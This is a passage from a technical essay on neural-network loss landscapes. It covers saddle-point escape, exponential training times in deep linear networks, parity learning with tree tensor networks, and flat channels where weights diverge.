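None of these theorems covers the quality of minima in a full transformer with many softmax attention layers trained on real text. Kawaguchi and Bengio's theorem applies to cross-entropy, but if a linear function of the inputs classifies all the training data correctly, a local minimum would need zero loss, which no finite weights attain. There are then no local minima, and so none where the Hessian could be positive definite.

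The theorems in the table also leave out normalization layers, which rescale a layer's outputs to a standard size. If normalization directly follows a weight matrix $W$, multiplying $W$ by a positive number doesn't change the network's output, which adds another flat direction. With weight decay, the regularized loss has no minima or other critical points, because shrinking a nonzero $W$ always lowers the penalty without changing the training error, and the normalization is undefined at $W=0$. Implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which breaks the exact scaling symmetry.

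## Whether the absence of poor minima makes training easy

Kawaguchi concluded from the theorem on deep linear networks that a deep model is harder to train than a convex one but "not too difficult", because it has no poor local minima. Without poor minima, an algorithm only has to keep going downhill, whereas if they were everywhere, it might have to search all of weight space, whose volume grows exponentially with the number of weights.

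For this to work, gradient descent must get past the saddle points in a reasonable number of steps, and the weights must settle somewhere instead of growing forever. The function

$$f(x)=\frac{x^2(x^2+3)}{(x^2+1)^2}$$

shows why the weights have to settle. Its only local minimum is the global one at $x=0$, where $f=0$. But $f$ peaks at $x=\pm\sqrt3$ and falls toward 1 beyond that, so gradient descent with small steps from $x=2$ moves off toward infinity and never gets below 1.

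Kawaguchi discussed only the saddles. For networks with one hidden layer, where all saddles are strict, he expected polynomial-time training to be possible. For deeper networks, he left the degenerate saddles as an open problem.

### Getting past strict saddles

The function $x^2-y^2$ has a saddle at the origin. Gradient descent with step size $\frac14$ halves $x$ and multiplies $y$ by $1.5$ at each step, so starting from $y=10^{-6}$, it takes 35 steps for $y$ to exceed 1. The escape time grows only logarithmically as the initial $|y|$ shrinks, and gradient descent gets stuck only if $y$ is exactly zero, which has probability zero for a random start.

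Lee and co-authors proved a general version of this in 2016. They showed that gradient descent with small steps on a smooth enough loss, started at a random point, almost surely converges to a point where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, provided it converges. Their theorem doesn't bound the number of steps. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) showed that this number can be exponential even when all the saddles on the way are strict.

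They constructed a smooth function of $d$ variables on which gradient descent passes close to $d$ saddles in turn. While it is leaving one saddle, the coordinates along which it will leave the later ones keep shrinking. Suppose, for illustration, that all coordinates start at the same size, and each halves at every step until gradient descent reaches the saddle it leaves along that coordinate, then grows by a factor of $1.5$ per step. Each saddle then takes about $2.7$ times as long to leave as the one before, and the tenth takes nearly 8,000 times as long as the first.

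A little noise solves this problem. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, add a small random displacement whenever the gradient is small and there has been no recent displacement. The starting points from which gradient descent gets stuck near a saddle form a thin band, and a random displacement is unlikely to land in it. Let $\beta$ and $\rho$ bound how fast the gradient and the Hessian can change. Apart from logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs

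$$\frac{\beta\,\big(L(W_0)-L_{\min}\big)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

steps to find a point where the gradient is at most $\varepsilon$ and no eigenvalue of the Hessian is below $-\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon}$. The number of weights enters only through the logarithms.

Two conditions limit what this implies for networks. The constants $\beta$ and $\rho$ exist only if the weights stay in a bounded region, since even the Hessian of $\frac12(1-vw)^2$ has entries that grow like $w^2$. The negative curvature must also be large enough for the algorithm to detect. In the three-weight loss $\frac12(1-w_1w_2w_3)^2$, the lowest eigenvalue at the strict saddle $(0,c,0)$ is $-|c|$. If $|c|$ is below $\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon}$, the algorithm may accept this saddle as a solution.

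### Degenerate saddles

At a degenerate saddle, the gradient and the Hessian give no direction of descent. *Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization* (Anandkumar and Ge, 2016) classifies such points by how fast the loss can fall near them. A critical point is a $p$-th order local minimum if the loss at any small distance $r$ from it is lower by at most a constant times $r^{p+1}$. Every critical point whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue is a second-order local minimum, even if it is not a true minimum.

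Anandkumar and Ge designed an algorithm that uses third derivatives and always converges to a third-order local minimum. They also proved that finding a fourth-order local minimum is NP-hard, even for well-behaved functions. In deep linear networks, whether the algorithm escapes the origin can depend on depth. With three weights, moving all of them from the origin to $t$ lowers the loss by about $t^3$, so the algorithm can detect the descent. With four weights, the loss falls by only about $t^4$, the origin is a third-order local minimum, and the algorithm may stop there. However, NP-hardness is a worst-case result, and in this example a descent direction is easy to find by hand.

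Gradient descent does leave such a saddle if it starts slightly to the right side of it, but slowly. With $k$ weights that all equal $s$, gradient descent with infinitely small steps follows

$$\dot s=s^{k-1}(1-s^k).$$

Going from $s=0.01$ to $s=0.5$ takes about 4 units of time for $k=2$, 98 for $k=3$ and 5,000 for $k=4$. Halving the starting value adds a constant to the time for $k=2$, but doubles it for $k=3$ and quadruples it for $k=4$.

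### Training time grows exponentially with depth

Shamir (2018) proved in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* that this slowness can affect training from standard random starting points. The networks have $k$ layers of one unit each, so the loss depends only on the product of the $k$ weights. One such loss is $(w_1\cdots w_k+1)^2$, which has no poor local minima.

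Xavier initialization, a common scheme, here means drawing each weight independently with mean 0 and variance 1. With probability exponentially close to 1, gradient descent then needs a number of steps exponential in $k$ to get within a fixed distance of the lowest loss, because a product of many such weights is almost always tiny. For normally distributed weights, $\log|w|$ averages about $-0.635$, so a product of 50 weights typically has a size of around $10^{-14}$. The derivative with respect to each weight contains the product of all the others, so it is tiny too. Shamir's main technical task was to show that the gradient stays small throughout a neighbourhood that takes exponentially many steps to leave.

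Starting all weights close to 1 avoids a tiny initial product, but training still takes exponential time if the target is negative, because the product has to pass through zero. The weights shrink almost in step, so their product becomes tiny long before any of them reaches zero. If all weights start at about 1 and the loss is $\frac12(w_1\cdots w_k+1)^2$, the weights take roughly $2^{k-2}/(k-2)$ units of time to fall to $\frac12$. That is about 32 for 10 layers, 15,000 for 20 and 10 million for 30. Eventually one weight crosses zero, the others start growing again, and training finishes. Shamir proved a nearly matching upper bound, so under mild conditions on the starting point, training takes no worse than exponential time.

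These results depend on the layers having one unit. Shamir also trained networks of two to eight layers with $25\times25$ matrices and the target $-I$, running each setting 50 times. Training time again seemed to grow exponentially under Xavier initialization and when the layers started as the identity plus very small noise (a standard deviation of 0.005 per entry at eight layers). It did not with larger noise (0.07 at eight layers). In several dimensions the product of the matrices can go around the zero matrix, although here it must still become singular on the way because its determinant has to change sign. In further experiments with other objectives, Shamir found that exponential training times were not particularly common.

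Width also reduces the problem at the start of training. A random layer with $d$ inputs and outputs and Xavier initialization barely changes the length of a vector when $d$ is large. After $k$ layers, the typical length is multiplied by about $e^{-k/(2d)}$, a loss of 2.5% for 50 layers of width 1,000. The gradients therefore don't vanish initially, but this doesn't prove that training converges.

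### Balanced starting points

Convergence proofs for deep linear networks assume a favourable starting point. Shamir reports that Bartlett and co-authors proved polynomial-time convergence when every layer starts exactly at the identity and the target matrix is positive semidefinite. If the target is symmetric but has a negative eigenvalue, gradient descent from the same starting point never converges to a solution. Arora and co-authors proved polynomial-time convergence from a wider set of starting points, but standard initializations are generally not in that set.

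A common assumption is that the layers are balanced, which for single weights means that they all have the same size. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps preserves balance, because the difference of any two squared weights stays constant. Suppose $k$ balanced weights have target 1 and start with a product $P_0$ between 0 and 1. The product then only increases, and the loss satisfies

$$\|\nabla L\|^2=2k\,P^{\,2-2/k}\,L\ \ge\ 2k\,P_0^{\,2-2/k}\,L .$$

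This is the PL\* condition, so the loss falls exponentially. For $P_0=\frac12$ and ten layers, the rate is at least 5.7, and adding layers doesn't slow training. But balance alone isn't enough, because if $P_0$ is negative, the weights shrink together toward the saddle at zero and never cross it.

The same conservation law prevents the weights of these chains from growing without bound. If one weight went to infinity, the others would too, and so would the product and the loss. Lejay and colleagues still say that rigorous convergence guarantees are confined to idealized or restrictive settings, and they leave how long it takes to escape saddles for future work.

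### Tree tensor networks

No target that a deep linear network can represent is computationally hard to learn, because regression finds the best linear function. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies a larger class of models that can represent hard targets.

Tree tensor networks generalize deep linear networks by arranging nodes in a tree instead of a chain. Each node can take several vectors, is linear in each of them separately, and passes its output to the node above. A node's weights form an array with one index for each input and one for the output. If every node has a single input, each array is a matrix and the result is a deep linear network.

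Such networks can compute logical formulas. The vector $(1,0)$ represents the bit 0, and $(0,1)$ represents the bit 1. A gate with two inputs is then a $2\times2\times2$ array whose entry at $(a,b,c)$ is 1 if the gate turns $a$ and $b$ into $c$, and 0 otherwise. A network of these arrays can evaluate any formula that uses each variable at most once. One such formula is the parity of a selected set of bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1.

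Kearns proved in 1998 that no algorithm can efficiently learn the parity of an unknown subset of $n$ bits from limited-precision averages over the data. Furman and colleagues model full-batch gradient descent as an algorithm that uses only such averages. For random inputs, different parities are uncorrelated, so no bounded quantity correlates noticeably with more than a few of the $2^n$ candidates. The gradient is therefore nearly the same for almost every subset.

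Furman and colleagues prove that every minimum-norm local minimum has zero loss, assuming the squared loss is averaged over all inputs and the network can represent the target exactly. A setting of the weights is minimum-norm if no other setting that computes the same function has a smaller sum of squared weights. They used the proof assistant Lean to check this theorem and another, that every critical point other than a global minimum is rank-deficient, meaning that it leaves part of the network's capacity unused.

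The proof constructs a direction of descent at any other minimum-norm critical point. Such a point has a connected group of $N$ nodes with unused directions between them. Change every node in the group by an amount $t$ along these directions. If only some of the nodes changed, an unused direction would meet a node that ignores it, and the output would stay the same. When all of them change, the output changes by $t^NU$, where one can choose $U$ to point toward the target. With $R$ for the current error, the loss changes by

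$$t^N\langle R,U\rangle+\tfrac12t^{2N}\|U\|^2,\qquad \langle R,U\rangle<0 .$$

This is negative for small $t$, so the point is not a minimum. But the more nodes have to change together, the flatter the descent is.

The minimum-norm condition is necessary, since Furman and colleagues give a poor minimum without it in a four-node network. They defend the condition by noting that it generalizes balance, that gradient descent with infinitely small steps preserves it, and that weight decay drives the weights toward it exponentially fast. The weight decay argument is weaker than it seems, because the theorem concerns minima of the unregularized loss, and weight decay can create poor minima even in deep linear networks.

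### Parity with four bits

For four bits the network has three nodes. One combines $x_1$ and $x_2$, another combines $x_3$ and $x_4$, and the top node combines their outputs. Give node $i$ the array with entries

$$\tfrac12\big[1+w_i(-1)^{a+b+c}\big].$$

For $w_i=1$ this is exactly the gate that computes the parity of two bits. For $w_i=0$ every entry is $\frac12$, and the node ignores its inputs. Multiplying the three arrays together and averaging the squared error over all inputs and outputs gives the loss

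$$\tfrac18(1-w_1w_2w_3)^2 ,$$

a quarter of the three-weight loss. At $w_1=w_2=w_3=0$ the network gives both answers the same score of $\frac12$ on every input, and this point is a degenerate saddle. The loss falls only if all three nodes change.

With $n$ bits there are $n-1$ nodes, and the same calculation gives a product of $n-1$ weights. If gradient descent starts from arrays of this form, it keeps them in this form, so the network trains exactly like a deep linear network with $n-1$ layers of one unit each. Setting all the weights to $0.1$ lowers the loss by about $2.5\times10^{-4}$ for four bits and $2.5\times10^{-8}$ for eight.

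Furman and colleagues prove that no other change to the arrays can lower the loss much faster. Near the saddle, the loss falls by at most a constant times the distance from the saddle raised to the power $n/2+1$, so the saddle has order at least $n/2$ in Anandkumar and Ge's terms. Furman and colleagues conjecture that the order is $n-2$, which agrees with their numerical checks for four and eight bits. It can't be higher because of the product of $n-1$ weights, so for four bits the order is exactly 2.

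The flatness depends on the target as well as on the network. If the same four-bit network only has to copy $x_1$, only the node that takes $x_1$ as input and the top node need to change. The loss along suitable arrays is then $\frac18(1-w_1w_3)^2$, and the same starting point is a strict saddle. In a balanced tree with 1,024 input bits, copying one bit involves 10 nodes, while computing the parity of all the bits involves 1,023.

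This is a plausible explanation of why parity is hard to learn, but it is unproven. The theorem about the saddle describes one point, and doesn't show that training from random weights comes near it or how long it stays. The hardness result also concerns the parity of an unknown subset of the bits. Someone who knew that the target was the parity of all bits could start with the right gates. The example does show that, under the minimum-norm condition, a surface can lack poor minima for a class of targets that gradient descent can't learn efficiently.

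### Channels to infinity

The weights of nonlinear networks can also fail to converge. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) describes long channels in which the loss keeps falling extremely slowly while some weights grow without limit. In the simplest case, the incoming weights of two hidden units approach each other and their output weights diverge with opposite signs.

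The two units then approximate a derivative. Take the activation tanh, output weights $A$ and $-A$, and incoming weights $1+\frac1{2A}$ and $1-\frac1{2A}$. As $A$ grows,

$$A\tanh\!\Big(\big(1+\tfrac1{2A}\big)x\Big)-A\tanh\!\Big(\big(1-\tfrac1{2A}\big)x\Big)\ \to\ x\,\tanh'(x).$$

Two tanh units cannot compute the function on the right exactly. If that function is the target, the error is proportional to $1/A^2$ and the squared loss to $1/A^4$, so the loss approaches zero only as $A$ goes to infinity. The slope along the channel is proportional to $1/A^5$, so if gradient descent follows the channel, $A$ grows like the sixth root of time, and reaching twice a given value of $A$ takes 64 times as long.

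Martinelli and colleagues trained networks with one or more hidden layers on several regression problems, using a standard random initialization. A substantial share of runs ended up in channels, and the share was larger for rougher target functions. At first glance, these runs seem to have reached a flat minimum, because the loss hardly changes and the smallest Hessian eigenvalues are tiny. However, the largest eigenvalue keeps growing as the weights diverge. The final losses were similar to those at ordinary minima, so ending up in a channel doesn't necessarily mean a poor solution. Martinelli and colleagues suspect that the channels lead to local minima at infinity. Their tests used smooth activations such as softplus and the sigmoid.

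A theorem about local minima doesn't cover these runs, because they never reach a local minimum. Lee and co-authors' result doesn't cover them either, because it assumes convergence. Weight decay would stop the growth, because its penalty increases with $A^2$ while the possible gain shrinks.

Kawaguchi's inference is therefore sound only under extra conditions. Gradient descent with occasional noise gets close to a global minimum in polynomial time if all local minima are global, the weights stay bounded, and every saddle has negative curvature of at least some fixed size. Linear networks with one hidden layer come close to meeting these conditions, but deeper ones have some saddles with no negative curvature. Gradient descent can also succeed when poor minima exist. Very wide ReLU networks have them, yet gradient descent from random weights provably reaches zero loss.
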